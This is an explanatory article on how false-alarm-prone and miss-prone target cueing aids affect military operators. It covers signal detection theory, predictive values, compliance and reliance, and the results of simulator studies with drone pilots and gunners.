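# False-alarm-prone and miss-prone target cueing aids in military supervisory tasks

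## What is a target cueing aid, and in what two ways can it err?

A target cueing aid is automation that examines sensor data, such as a video feed, and alerts a human operator to a possible target or fault. The US Army's term for an aid that flags possible targets is aided target recognition, or AiTR. The operator still decides whether the object is a target and what to do about it. Armed forces want such aids for supervisory tasks, in which a person oversees automated vehicles or systems, steps in when necessary, and usually has other work at the same time.

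No cueing aid is always right. It can raise an alert when there is no target, which is a false alarm, or fail to raise one when there is a target, which is a miss. Researchers have studied how each error changes what operators do for more than two decades, mostly in simulators and often with students as the operators. Some of the aids they tested pointed to enemy soldiers, some to faults on an aircraft's gauges, and some to other aircraft on a collision course. The task matters because an operator may be able to check a simple gauge at a glance, while searching terrain takes much longer.

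According to Soldier Systems' *C5ISR Center Research Connects Aided Target Recognition with Small UAS* (2025), soldiers with small drones still search large areas for long periods by watching the video themselves, and Army researchers are working to add aided target recognition to the drones.

### A gunner with a robot and a radio

Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, studied an overloaded operator. The Army was then planning a tank-like vehicle crewed by a commander, a driver and a gunner. The platoon would also have an unmanned ground vehicle, but no crew member would have the sole job of running it. In a computer model of crew workload that Mitchell built in 2005, the gunner appeared to have the most spare capacity to take on the robot. At some points, however, the modeled gunner stopped looking for and engaging targets to deal with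 the robot. Chen and Terrence warn that in a real operation this "could be catastrophic for the team and mission".

Twenty-four university students each completed three drives of about 15 minutes in a simulated crew station. On one screen, which showed the view outside the vehicle, the participant used a joystick to turn the sensors through a full circle, fired at hostile figures and reported civilians aloud. There were ten hostile figures and ten civilians along the route. A second screen was for the robot. Depending on the drive, the participant watched its video, watched the video and examined still images from its scans, or steered it by hand. Meanwhile, a recorded voice asked a question every 33 seconds, such as where the enemy was in relation to the robot, or whether a radio call sign was one of three the participant had to remember.

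The aid's only task in this experiment was to detect hostile targets around the gunner's own vehicle. For each alert, a red dot appeared beside a small overhead diagram of the vehicle, in one of eight directions, and one of eight small vibrating devices around the participant's waist buzzed on the matching side. A gunner busy with the robot's video could therefore tell from the vibration that an enemy might be to the left rear, without looking at the gunnery screen.

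Finding hostile targets was the automated task, the one the aid helped with. The robot and the radio questions were concurrent tasks, which the participant did at the same time without the aid's help. The raw data was the outside view, which the aid processed. The participant could also inspect it directly at any time, but had to look away from the robot to do so.

In an earlier experiment with an aid that made no errors, Chen and Terrence found that cueing improved performance on both the gunnery task and the concurrent tasks. However, participants with the aid noticed fewer of the civilians, for whom there were no alerts, and the researchers took this as a sign that they were looking at the gunnery screen less. When the aid starts to err, performance suffers more if the operator has shifted attention in this way.

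### Why fewer misses mean more false alarms

The standard vocabulary for these errors comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people and machines separate signals from noise. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, apply it to an aid that detected faults on a gauge, and its four outcomes also apply to the gunner's aid. An alert is a hit if there is a target and a false alarm if there is not. Silence is a miss if there is a target and a correct rejection if there is not.

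Three proportions describe how often these outcomes occur. The base rate, p, is the share of scenes that contain a target. The hit rate, H, is the share of target scenes in which the aid alerts, so the miss rate is 1 − H. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of empty scenes in which the aid alerts. F is easily confused with the share of alerts that are false, which is often much larger.

Errors arise because targets and non-targets can look alike to a sensor. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information* (2024) adds that target classification algorithms perform poorly in complex, changing surroundings that their training data did not capture. Suppose the aid's software scores every scene for how target-like it is. Scenes with soldiers score higher on average, but a sun-warmed rock may outscore a soldier half hidden behind a wall. Because the scores overlap, somebody has to choose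 the threshold, which is the score at which the aid will alert.

How far apart the two sets of scores lie is a separate matter, which signal detection theory calls sensitivity and writes as d′ ("d-prime"). If both sets follow bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of zero means the scores carry no information about targets. Better cameras or algorithms can raise d′, but moving the threshold can't.

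Suppose an invented sensor with a d′ of about 1.64 scores 100 scenes, 20 of them with targets. The empty scenes' scores centre on 0 and the target scenes' scores on 1.64. With the threshold at 0, the aid alerts in half of the empty scenes and 95% of the target scenes (H = .95, F = .50), producing 19 hits, 1 miss and 40 false alarms. With the threshold at 1.64, it alerts in 5% of the empty scenes and half of the target scenes (H = .50, F = .05), producing 10 hits, 10 misses and 4 false alarms. Halfway between, there are about 4 misses and 16 false alarms. Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other, because the same threshold applies to both sets of scores.

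Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, used this tradeoff in an experiment with student pilots. Their aid detected other aircraft on course to pass within three miles. At a neutral threshold, it caught 36 of 46 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms in 34 harmless encounters. Lowering the threshold raised the number of conflicts caught to 42 and the number of false alarms to 16. Wickens and Colcombe note that designers usually choose a low threshold because they assume that a miss does more harm than a false alarm.

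### How far to believe an alert, or a silence

An operator in the middle of a mission does not see H or F. The vibrating device buzzes or it does not, and the operator needs to know how likely a target is in either case. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, use two standard measures for this. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability that there is a target, given an alert. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the probability that there is no target, given silence. Both follow from Bayes' theorem:

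PPV = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

NPV = (1 − p)(1 − F) / ((1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H))

PPV is the number of hits divided by all the alerts, and NPV is the number of correct rejections divided by all the silences. For the invented sensor at its low threshold, PPV is 19 out of 59, or 32%, and NPV is 40 out of 41, or 98%. About two in three alerts are therefore false, but silence is almost always correct. At the high threshold, PPV rises to 71% and NPV falls to 88%.

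That 88% is only 8 percentage points better than an operator could do without the aid by assuming "no target" every time, since 80 of the 100 scenes are empty. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) points out that even very sensitive detectors often give mostly false warnings. One reason is that a low base rate also lowers PPV.

Experimenters often describe an aid by its reliability, the share of its outputs that are correct. Reliability can change even when the aid's sensitivity does not. The invented sensor is correct in 59 scenes at the low threshold and in 86 at the high one. Most of the scenes are empty, so a threshold that produces fewer alerts makes the aid correct more often, even if it misses half of the targets. Reliability also does not show whether the aid's errors are false alarms or misses.

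Researchers call an aid false-alarm-prone if all or most of its errors are false alarms, and miss-prone if all or most are misses. Chen and Terrence gave half of their participants a false-alarm-prone aid and the other half a miss-prone aid. Both aids were 60% reliable, making eight errors in 20 events, all false alarms for the first group and all misses for the second. The table compares these aids with the invented sensor and the cockpit alert, using predictive values calculated from the counts.

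| Aid and what it detected | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented sensor (targets), low threshold | 19 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 32% | 98% |
| Invented sensor (targets), high threshold | 10 | 10 | 4 | 76 | 71% | 88% |
| Wickens and Colcombe (air traffic conflicts), low threshold | 42 | 4 | 16 | 18 | 72% | 82% |
| Wickens and Colcombe (air traffic conflicts), neutral threshold | 36 | 10 | 10 | 24 | 78% | 71% |
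| Chen and Terrence (hostile targets), false-alarm-prone | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 56% | 100% |
| Chen and Terrence (hostile targets), miss-prone | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 56% |

A real sensor is unlikely to produce the error patterns in the last two rows. When scores overlap, an aid that never misses will usually have to alert almost all the time. Chen and Terrence fixed the number of each error in advance, so they could have an aid with no misses or one with no false alarms. This lets an experiment isolate the effect of one type of error, but it also gives participants an aid that is never wrong when it stays silent, or never wrong when it alerts, which few operators in the field will ever have.

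### Compliance and reliance

An operator can trust an aid's alerts without trusting its silence, or the reverse. Joachim Meyer raised this possibility in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). He analyzed it more fully in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), where he called the two responses compliance and reliance.

Compliance means acting on an alert as if it were true. For example, a gunner who feels a buzz on the left side immediately swings the sensors left to find the enemy.

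Relying on the aid means taking no precautions while it is silent. A gunner who feels no cue keeps steering the robot without stopping to scan the scene outside.

Compliance and reliance are both matters of degree, and researchers infer them from behaviour. Slow or missing responses to alerts indicate weak compliance. When reliance is weak, operators keep checking the raw data even while the aid is silent, and their other tasks suffer. Dixon and colleagues, for example, had participants do a joystick tracking task while an aid monitored a gauge for faults, and measured the tracking only in the seconds before any fault or alert. Poor tracking in those seconds suggested that participants were watching the gauge themselves.

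Neither complying with alerts nor relying on silence is good or bad in itself. A gunner who complied with every alert from the low-threshold sensor would check 59 alerts and find 19 targets, and would miss one target by relying on the sensor's silence. With the high-threshold sensor, the gunner would check only 14 alerts but miss ten targets. A sensible operator would adjust to each aid. On Meyer's analysis, as Wiczorek and colleagues summarise it, compliance should depend on PPV and reliance on NPV.

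If the aid misses an enemy soldier while the vehicle's gunner is looking at the robot's video, the soldier may get the first shot. A single false alarm perhaps wastes only a few seconds, but operators who have had many may respond late to the next alert or ignore it. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

Some operators go further and turn the alarm off. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) supplied in response to a freedom-of-information request, found that the ship never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* (1988) adds that the main operator of the console that should have identified the missiles had switched off its audible missile warning. He later explained that it went off too easily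 and distracted him from his other signal analysis. Neither of the console's two operators saw a missile warning on the screen. The U.S. Naval Institute could not establish that the ship's sensors had picked up the missiles in time, so the sound might have made no difference. If the console did register them, however, the screen was the only warning the operator had left on.

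## How should an operator respond to each kind of aid?

An operator who hears an alert needs to know how likely it is to be true. How often the aid misses targets makes no difference at that moment. When the aid is silent, only the chance of a miss matters. Meyer's 2004 paper examined the best response to a warning, using a simplified cockpit system that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can make an engine fail. Wiczorek and colleagues report that, in his analysis, NPV should not affect compliance and PPV should not affect reliance. If the ice warning is right nine times out of ten, for example, a pilot should react to it in the same way whether the system misses no ice or half of it.

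According to Dixon and colleagues, Meyer's work implies, without stating outright, that compliance and reliance are independent, so more false alarms should lower only compliance and more misses should lower only reliance. Several experiments, including theirs, have since found that false alarms also weaken reliance.

The prediction about errors is less exact than the one about predictive values. The high-threshold sensor from the 100-scene example has 10 misses and 76 correct rejections, which gives an NPV of 88%. If 40 of those correct rejections became false alarms, NPV would fall to 78% because the aid would be silent in fewer empty scenes. A sensible operator would rely on the aid less, even though it missed no more targets than before. False alarms leave NPV unchanged only if the aid never misses, as in Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm-prone condition, or if the experimenter holds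 NPV constant. Wiczorek and colleagues held one predictive value at 90% while they set the other at 75% or 95%.

### Act, ignore or check

The prediction follows from a simple calculation of losses. Whether the aid alerts or stays silent, the operator can treat the scene as containing a target, treat it as empty, or check the raw data before deciding. For the gunner with the robot, treating a scene as containing a target might mean halting the vehicle and warning the platoon. Checking might mean turning away from the robot's video for a few seconds to look outside.

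Let a missed target cost 10, a needless response 1 and a check 0.3, and assume that a check always reveals the truth. These costs are an illustration and are not Meyer's own numbers. If q is the probability that the scene contains a target, the average costs are:

Treat as a target: (1 − q) × 1

Treat as empty: q × 10

Check: 0.3

The value of q is PPV after an alert and 1 − NPV after silence. Independence here means only that neither predictive value enters the other's calculation. The table gives the results for the invented sensor, which is false-alarm-prone at its low threshold and miss-prone at its high one.

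| Aid and its output | Probability of a target | Treat as a target | Treat as empty | Check | Cheapest act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm-prone, alert | 32% | 0.68 | 3.22 | 0.30 | Check |
| False-alarm-prone, silence | 2% | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.30 | Rely |
| Miss-prone, alert | 71% | 0.29 | 7.14 | 0.30 | Comply |
| Miss-prone, silence | 12% | 0.88 | 1.16 | 0.30 | Check |

An operator using the false-alarm-prone aid should check every alert but trust the aid when it is silent. With the miss-prone aid, the operator should act on every alert immediately and check for targets whenever the aid is silent. The miss-prone aid's silence is such weak evidence that no target is present that even treating every silent scene as a target would do less harm than trusting the silence.

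Under these costs, checking is best whenever the probability of a target is between 3% and 70%. The lower limit is the cost of a check divided by the cost of a miss. The upper limit is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a check to the cost of a needless response. The probability is just outside this range when the false-alarm-prone aid is silent (2.4%) and when the miss-prone aid gives an alert (71.4%), so checking is only slightly worse in those two cases.

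The advice can therefore change with the penalty for checking. If glancing at a simple gauge carries a penalty of only 0.1, checking becomes best in all four rows, and a sensible operator would treat both aids the same way. If searching a hillside carries a penalty of 1, checking is never worthwhile. The operator should then comply with alerts from both aids and rely on the false-alarm-prone aid's silence. With the miss-prone aid, the operator should assume every scene contains a target, which makes the aid useless. For this reason alone, results from an experiment with gauges may not carry over to searching terrain.

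Operators can also miss targets when they check. If they overlooked one target in ten, the average loss from checking an alert from the false-alarm-prone aid would rise from 0.30 to 0.62, only slightly below the 0.68 for complying without checking.

Neither aid reduces the operator's total loss much here. Over 100 scenes, the best policy gives a loss of 27.7 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 29.8 with the miss-prone one, compared with 30 for an operator who has no aid and checks every scene. A cueing aid helps more when each check adds a larger loss or when the aid separates targets from non-targets better than this sensor does.

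Complying with an alert sometimes has the lower expected cost even when the operator disagrees with it. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) analyses a case in which an alert indicates to a control-room operator that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. A needless trip to inspect the container costs 750 shekels, and cleaning one that still holds milk costs 5,040. The alert is so trustworthy that the expected cost of starting to clean is well under one shekel when the operator agrees with it. Complying remains the best choice even when the operator thinks the container still holds milk, so the operator contributes nothing to the decision.

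### How far people follow the arithmetic

*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes a similar three-way choice, credited to Yang, and compares it with what people did. In the experiment, 125 university students played drone operators for 100 ten-second trials each. They used a joystick to hold a drifting circle over a cross-hair and reported any human figure in a set of four surveillance images. An aid advised them whether the images contained a figure. The five groups had different aids, ranging from one with a PPV of 18% and an NPV of 96% to one with a PPV of 67% and an NPV of 75%.

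Participants could see only one display at a time, so they had to leave the tracking task to check the images. Schuler estimated that they lost 3.97 tracking points on average per check, while a correct answer about the images earned at most 5. By his calculation, checking was never worthwhile. Participants should have followed every alert if PPV was above 50%, ignored every alert if it was below, and trusted the aid whenever it gave no alert.

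They moved some way towards this. The groups checked between 63% and 85% of alerts on average in the first 25 trials, and between 40% and 65% in the last 25. That is still a lot, given that checking was supposedly never worthwhile. However, Schuler may have overestimated how much checking hurt performance, because the estimate came from comparing trials in which participants checked with trials in which they did not, and weaker trackers may have checked more often.

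*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* reports Meyer's 2001 experiment, in which students used a warning indicator during a visual detection task that resembled controlling a production process. Meyer varied how valid the warning was and how close it appeared to the thing the students were judging. The students adjusted partly to the warning's validity, but they kept responding to invalid warnings until the end of the experiment and made less than the best use of valid ones. Meyer's later analysis is therefore better read as a standard for judging operators than as a forecast of what they will do.

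### What checking takes away from other work

The two aids require checks at different times, and the checks disrupt different tasks. With the false-alarm-prone aid, an operator who follows the table checks the raw data only after alerts. Each check of a true alert delays the response to a real target, which worsens performance on the automated task. During the 41 silences, the operator can ignore the raw data and attend to the concurrent task.

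With the miss-prone aid, the operator responds immediately to 14 alerts and makes 86 checks while the aid is silent. No alert prompts these checks, so the operator has to remember to make them, and they take time from the concurrent task. The gunner would keep looking up from the robot's video at a scene that usually contains no target.

Wickens and Colcombe point out that lowering an aid's alert threshold affects the concurrent task in two opposing ways. Operators have less reason to watch the raw data while the aid is silent, but the aid interrupts them more often, and they will probably check most of those alerts eventually. The interruptions may disrupt the task as much as watching the raw data would have, or more. In the invented example, the false-alarm-prone aid requires fewer checks overall, but the gunner cannot choose when they come, whereas a look outside during silence can wait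 until the robot has passed an obstacle.

Responding late does not always hurt performance on the automated task either. In Wickens and Colcombe's air traffic task, information about the other aircraft's path became more reliable the longer a pilot waited, so the researchers expected that a slower response might be more accurate. A gunner cannot wait like this when a soldier is aiming at the vehicle.

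### Measuring compliance and reliance

Researchers infer compliance and reliance from behaviour such as what operators report, how fast they respond, where they look and how well they do their other work, but each of these can be misleading.

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, which is the share of alerts after which the operator also reports a target, or the share of silences after which the operator reports none. An operator who trusts the aid will often agree with it, but so will one who checks everything, if the aid is usually right. Schuler notes that if people can always see the truth, their agreement rate will match the aid's accuracy.

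Separating the aid's correct outputs from its errors helps show whether participants checked the gauge themselves. In Dixon and colleagues' gauge-fault experiment, participants with the false-alarm-prone aid agreed with 93% of true alerts but only 35% of false ones. If they had followed alerts blindly, the two figures would have been about the same, so they must often have read the gauge. Participants with the miss-prone aid agreed with only 5% of its incorrect silences, so they caught nearly all the faults it missed. They were evidently watching the gauge closely.

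Schuler's one-display-at-a-time arrangement goes further, because the computer can record every check. A researcher can then count "blind" compliance, in which the operator follows an alert without checking the raw data, separately from agreement after a check. Schuler also pooled data from 22 studies of people doing two or more tasks at once. Average agreement with alerts was 74% in the studies that did not record whether people had checked, while average blind compliance was 44% in the studies that did. Only three studies supplied the first figure and twelve the second, and their tasks differed, so the figures only suggest a large difference between the two measures. Hiding the raw data behind a switch also makes checking take more effort than it would with two screens side by side, which may itself change how often people check.

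Researchers usually measure the cry-wolf effect by response time. After true alerts, Dixon and colleagues' participants took an average of 1.69 seconds to report the fault with the false-alarm-prone aid and 0.41 seconds with a perfect one. The participants eventually agreed with nearly all of these alerts, so the researchers concluded that they had been double-checking the gauge before responding. This counts as weak compliance, but it may also be good judgment, because only 56% of that aid's alerts were true, and at the illustrative costs above an operator should check such an alert. Other work may also slow an operator's response. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots took longer to respond to traffic conflicts when the researchers made the tracking task harder, although the aid was no less accurate.

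Eye tracking can show where the delay comes from. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, had 65 engineering students track a cursor, manage fuel and watch four engine gauges in a flight simulation. One group had no alarm, and the other four had one that never sounded falsely but missed between one and five of the 16 gauge faults in each ten-minute block, depending on the group. The researchers measured how long participants looked at each task and analysed the periods with an alarm separately from the silent ones.

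Since this alarm's only errors were misses, Onnasch and colleagues expected it to change where people looked only during silence. In the group whose alarm missed the most faults, the time participants spent looking at the gauges rose over three blocks, but only while the alarm was silent. This fits the part of the independence prediction that concerns misses. Gaze is harder to interpret while an alarm is on. The alarm did not show which of the four gauges had failed, so even a participant who trusted it completely had to look. An eye tracker also does not detect a check made from the corner of the eye. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, used visual scanning in the same way with an aid that monitored a simulated drone's system health.

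Performance on the concurrent task is a less direct sign of reliance. A score for the whole session combines the effect of watching the raw data with the effect of interruptions. Dixon and colleagues avoided this by measuring tracking only before any fault or alert. People can also hide the effect for a while by working harder. In Onnasch and colleagues' last block, average tracking error was nearly the same in all five groups, but since the first block it had risen in the group with the most misses and fallen in the other four.

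Wiczorek and colleagues used a more formal measure, taken from signal detection theory. Sixty students judged whether a blurred grid of nine digits contained a 3. In two of the four blocks, a red or green cue appeared two seconds before each image to give the aid's verdict, "threat" or "no threat". In the other two blocks there was no cue, and these served as the baseline. The measure is the operator's own threshold for reporting a target, called the criterion, c:

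c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H and F are now the operator's hit and false-alarm rates, not the aid's. A negative c means that the operator tends to report a target, and a positive c that the operator tends not to. Compliance and reliance are shifts away from the unaided criterion:

Compliance = c(unaided) − c(after an alert)

Reliance = c(after silence) − c(unaided)

For example, an operator with no aid might report a target in 79% of target scenes and 21% of empty ones, which gives a c of 0. If the same operator reports a target in 95% of target scenes and 50% of empty ones after an alert, c falls to −0.82 and compliance is 0.82. If an alert doesn't change the operator's criterion, compliance is 0.

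The advantage of this method is its baseline. Wiczorek and colleagues took the idea from *Defining and measuring physicians' responses to clinical reminders*, a paper on software that prompts doctors. A doctor who would have ordered a test anyway has not complied with the reminder to order it, although the agreement rate would count the order as a success. Similarly, a nervous gunner who reports enemies everywhere will agree with most alerts without paying attention to them.

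But a larger shift does not always mean more trust. After an alert with a PPV of 90%, and with equal penalties for both kinds of mistake, the best criterion is −2.2 divided by the operator's sensitivity, d′, which is −2.2 for a person with a d′ of 1 and −1.1 for a person with a d′ of 2. The more sensitive person therefore shifts less and appears less compliant, even if both use the best criterion. Practice can also shrink the shift by raising d′, and the students in this experiment got better at the unaided task between the first baseline block and the second.

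The estimates also rest on few events. Each block with cues had 100 images, half of them containing a 3. When the researchers measured compliance, 90% of alerts were correct, so each block had only four or five false alerts. One careless click on one of these could change a participant's false-alarm rate after an alert by 20 percentage points or more. The method also requires a yes-or-no answer about every scene, which a gunner busy steering a robot does not give for every stretch of empty road.

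## What did false alarms and misses do to drone operators in the first simulator studies?

Some of the earliest drone experiments to compare false alarms and misses came from the University of Illinois, where Christopher Wickens, Stephen Dixon and colleagues worked under a US Army contract. The series began with *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control* (Wickens and Dixon, 2002), a study of the workload of flying a single drone. In the later experiments described here, the researchers added an aid that sounded an alert when it detected a fault on the aircraft's gauges. Pilots also had to search for targets at the same time, without the aid's help.

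In the simulator that Wickens and colleagues describe, each leg of the flight began with a message box that gave the pilot coordinates to fly to and a question about the site, called the command target. The message disappeared after 15 seconds, but the pilot could press a key to see it again. On arrival, the pilot circled the site, steered and zoomed a camera, and answered the question, such as which weapons were on the south side of a building. Along the way, the pilot also had to spot small, camouflaged "targets of opportunity" in the video image.

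Meanwhile, any of the drone's systems could fail. The pilot had 30 seconds to report a fault before the screen flashed red and a loud alarm sounded. Faults occurred either while the pilot was just flying the drone (low workload) or while the pilot was examining a target through the camera (high workload).

### Two experiments with an unreliable alert

Dixon and Wickens (2006) report two experiments in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, with 32 participants in the first and 24 in the second, including some licensed pilots. Two technical reports from 2003 and 2004 appear to describe the same experiments. McCarley and Wickens summarise both in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, as does Sanchez (2006) in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid*.

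In the first experiment, one group had no aid, one had a perfect alert, and two had alerts that were 67% reliable. According to Sanchez, one of the unreliable alerts made only false alarms and the other only misses. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert were worse at detecting faults than pilots with the miss-prone alert or no aid. Pilots with the miss-prone alert did worse at finding targets of opportunity. Sanchez takes this as a sign that watching the gauges drew their attention away from the search.

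Accounts differ on how much a perfect alert helped. Sanchez reports that it improved performance on every task, but McCarley and Wickens report that it did not help pilots find targets of opportunity. An autopilot did help with that search, and even one that was 67% reliable was better than none.

The pilots rated the false-alarm-prone alert as more reliable than the miss-prone one, although the two were equally reliable and they caught fewer faults with the false-alarm-prone one. Sanchez suggests that the extra work of watching the gauges lowered the miss-prone alert's rating.

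In the second experiment, the aids made both kinds of error, as a real sensor would. One aid was 80% reliable and made one false alarm and one miss. Two others were 60% reliable. The false-alarm-prone aid made three false alarms and one miss, and the miss-prone aid made three misses and one false alarm. Pilots responded to alerts more slowly with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the miss-prone aid. High workload also delayed fault detection more in the false-alarm-prone group than in any other.

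In the concurrent tasks, pilots with either of the 60% aids took longer to find targets of opportunity than pilots with no aid, and about two seconds longer to detect command targets. If anything, the false-alarm-prone aid slowed the search for targets of opportunity more, but the difference was not statistically significant. McCarley and Wickens suggest that pilots with many false alarms spent more time inspecting the gauges after each alert. In that case, responding to alerts would have slowed the search, and the delay would not show that pilots trusted the aid any less when it was silent.

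Repeated requests for the flight instructions were a clearer sign of a problem specific to misses. Pilots with the miss-prone aid called the instructions up again 8.5 times on average, compared with 3 times for pilots with no aid and a little over 5 times in the other two groups. Perhaps watching the gauges left them less able to remember the instructions.

Dixon and Wickens concluded from the two experiments that false alarms reduce compliance, that misses reduce reliance, and that the two responses are "relatively independent of each other". The evidence is stronger for the effect of false alarms on compliance. In both experiments, participants handled faults worse with the false-alarm-prone aid, but the second experiment gave only mixed support for the idea that misses do more harm to the concurrent tasks.

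### The cry-wolf effect

Researchers usually credit the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz with the idea that false alarms weaken the response to later true ones. His book *Cry Wolf* (1984) has a chapter on "the false alarm effect". Other chapters cover the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat, how people protect themselves under time pressure, and attempts to restore a warning's credibility by explaining why earlier ones were false.

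Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, tested for probability matching in 138 students who were busy with a demanding manual task. Probability matching means responding to about the same share of alarms as one expects to be true. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. Someone who matched probabilities with an aid whose alerts were true 75% of the time (a PPV of 75%) would ignore a quarter of its alerts, including about a quarter of the true ones if they had no way to tell true alerts from false ones.

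Sanchez points out that most experiments of this kind gave people no way to check an alarm before deciding whether to respond, so they could show distrust only by ignoring it. He writes that when people can check, researchers seldom see the cry-wolf effect, and people usually show distrust by spending extra time and effort on checking.

The drone pilots could check alerts against the gauges in front of them. But a pilot steering a camera may put off looking until the 30 seconds have run out. The simulator would then record a missed fault, whether the pilot had dismissed the alert or only delayed checking it. Sanchez also notes that Dixon and Wickens had to use performance on each task to infer where the pilots had directed their attention.

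### Following the pilots' eyes

Wickens and colleagues therefore repeated part of the work in 2005 with an eye tracker. Thirty-nine student pilots each flew one practice leg and nine experimental legs, with ten faults in total. One group had no aid and one had a perfect auditory alert. The other two had alerts that the researchers described as 60% reliable. As in the earlier experiment, one of these alerts made three false alarms and one miss, and the other made three misses and one false alarm.

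The "60%" figure counts four errors against ten faults and leaves out all the time when nothing was wrong and the aid was correctly silent. The share of alerts that were correct, called the positive predictive value (PPV), was considerably higher. With ten real faults, the false-alarm-prone aid gave nine true alerts and three false ones, so its PPV was 75%. The miss-prone aid gave seven true alerts and one false one, so its PPV was 88%.

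| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge faults caught, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Time to respond to a fault, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Gauge faults caught, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond to a fault, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time to first look at the gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
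| Share of gaze on the gauges, low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Share of gaze on the search image, low workload | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Targets of opportunity found, low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Time to find a target of opportunity, low workload | 6.1 s | 6.5 s | 7.6 s | 10.1 s |

The time to first look starts at the alert for the three groups with an aid, and at the fault for the group without one.

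Neither kind of error affected the pilots' main job. All four groups flew the route and answered the questions about command targets roughly equally well, so any drop in performance was in monitoring the gauges and searching for targets of opportunity.

### After an alert

False alarms did little harm when pilots were not busy. Under low workload, pilots in every group caught every fault, and those with any kind of alert responded in less than half the time unaided pilots took.

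Under high workload, the cry-wolf effect was large. Pilots with the perfect or miss-prone aid looked at the gauges about four seconds after an alert. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds, nearly as long as unaided pilots took to notice a fault. With the false-alarm-prone aid, pilots responded after 23.3 seconds on average, close to the 30-second limit, and caught only 42% of the faults. The aid had missed only one fault in ten, so it had probably signaled most of the faults they failed to catch.

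Pilots with the miss-prone aid caught 58%, and their failures may have had a different cause. They looked promptly when the alert sounded, but the aid gave no alert for three of the ten faults. If most of those three came while the pilots were busy, they could account for all the faults this group failed to catch. The unannounced faults would also have raised the group's average response time, since pilots had to discover them on their own.

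Both groups did far worse than the pilots with no aid, who caught 92% of faults. The unaided pilots knew that nothing would alert them to a fault, and may have kept checking the gauges routinely even while using the camera. The researchers reported how pilots divided their gaze only for low workload, so we can't tell from their data whether this happened.

Wickens and colleagues tried to work out how pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid spent the extra time before responding. With this aid, pilots responded about 19 seconds later than with the perfect aid, but first looked at the gauges only 11.5 seconds later. The researchers attribute the remaining 7.5 seconds of this cry-wolf delay to pilots examining the gauges to make sure the alert was true.

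The second part is doubtful because the two averages do not seem to cover the same faults. Unaided pilots took an average of 19 seconds to look at the gauges but only 11.5 seconds to respond. They could have responded before looking, on average, only if they noticed many faults in their peripheral vision. The 16-second delay before the first look does not depend on this subtraction.

The difference between PPVs of 75% and 88% seems small to have produced a fourfold difference in the time to first look. The instructions may have contributed, because Wickens and colleagues told the pilots in advance whether an imperfect aid would tend to make false alarms or misses. Some pilots may have discounted the false-alarm-prone aid's alerts before hearing a false one. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this warning from that of the false alarms themselves.

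Each pilot also encountered very few errors by the aid, and only three of the type it was prone to. A few errors can change behaviour, at least in driving. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* (2023), drivers who had received a false warning of an approaching emergency vehicle were slower to move over for a later, true one, and it made no difference whether they had received one false warning or two. The greater problem for the drone pilots is measurement, because ten faults divided between two levels of workload leave only a few per pilot at each level, and one missed fault changes a pilot's score a great deal.

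The groups were also small, since the reported statistics imply that most of the analyses included about 30 of the 39 pilots, or seven or eight per group. The comparisons between the two unreliable aids appear to use one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. The reported p-value for the difference in faults caught, 42% against 58%, is .04, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the predicted direction about 4% of the time. A two-sided test would double this to .08, above the usual cut-off of .05. The difference in response time, 23.3 seconds against 14.8, would be significant on either test. The evidence that false alarms delayed the pilots is therefore stronger than the evidence that they made pilots miss more faults than the miss-prone aid did.

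### While the aid is silent

If an alerting system misses faults, pilots should look away from the search image to check the gauges, which should hurt their search before any alert sounds. Wickens and colleagues tested this by measuring where pilots looked under low workload and by counting only the targets of opportunity that appeared when no fault had occurred.

Pilots with the perfect aid spent 5.7% of their gaze on the gauges, less than half the share for pilots with no aid. Pilots with the miss-prone aid spent 18.6%, more than those with no aid. They spent 45.5% of their gaze on the search image, compared with 56.4% for pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid. The miss-prone group also found the fewest targets, 61%, and took the longest to find them.

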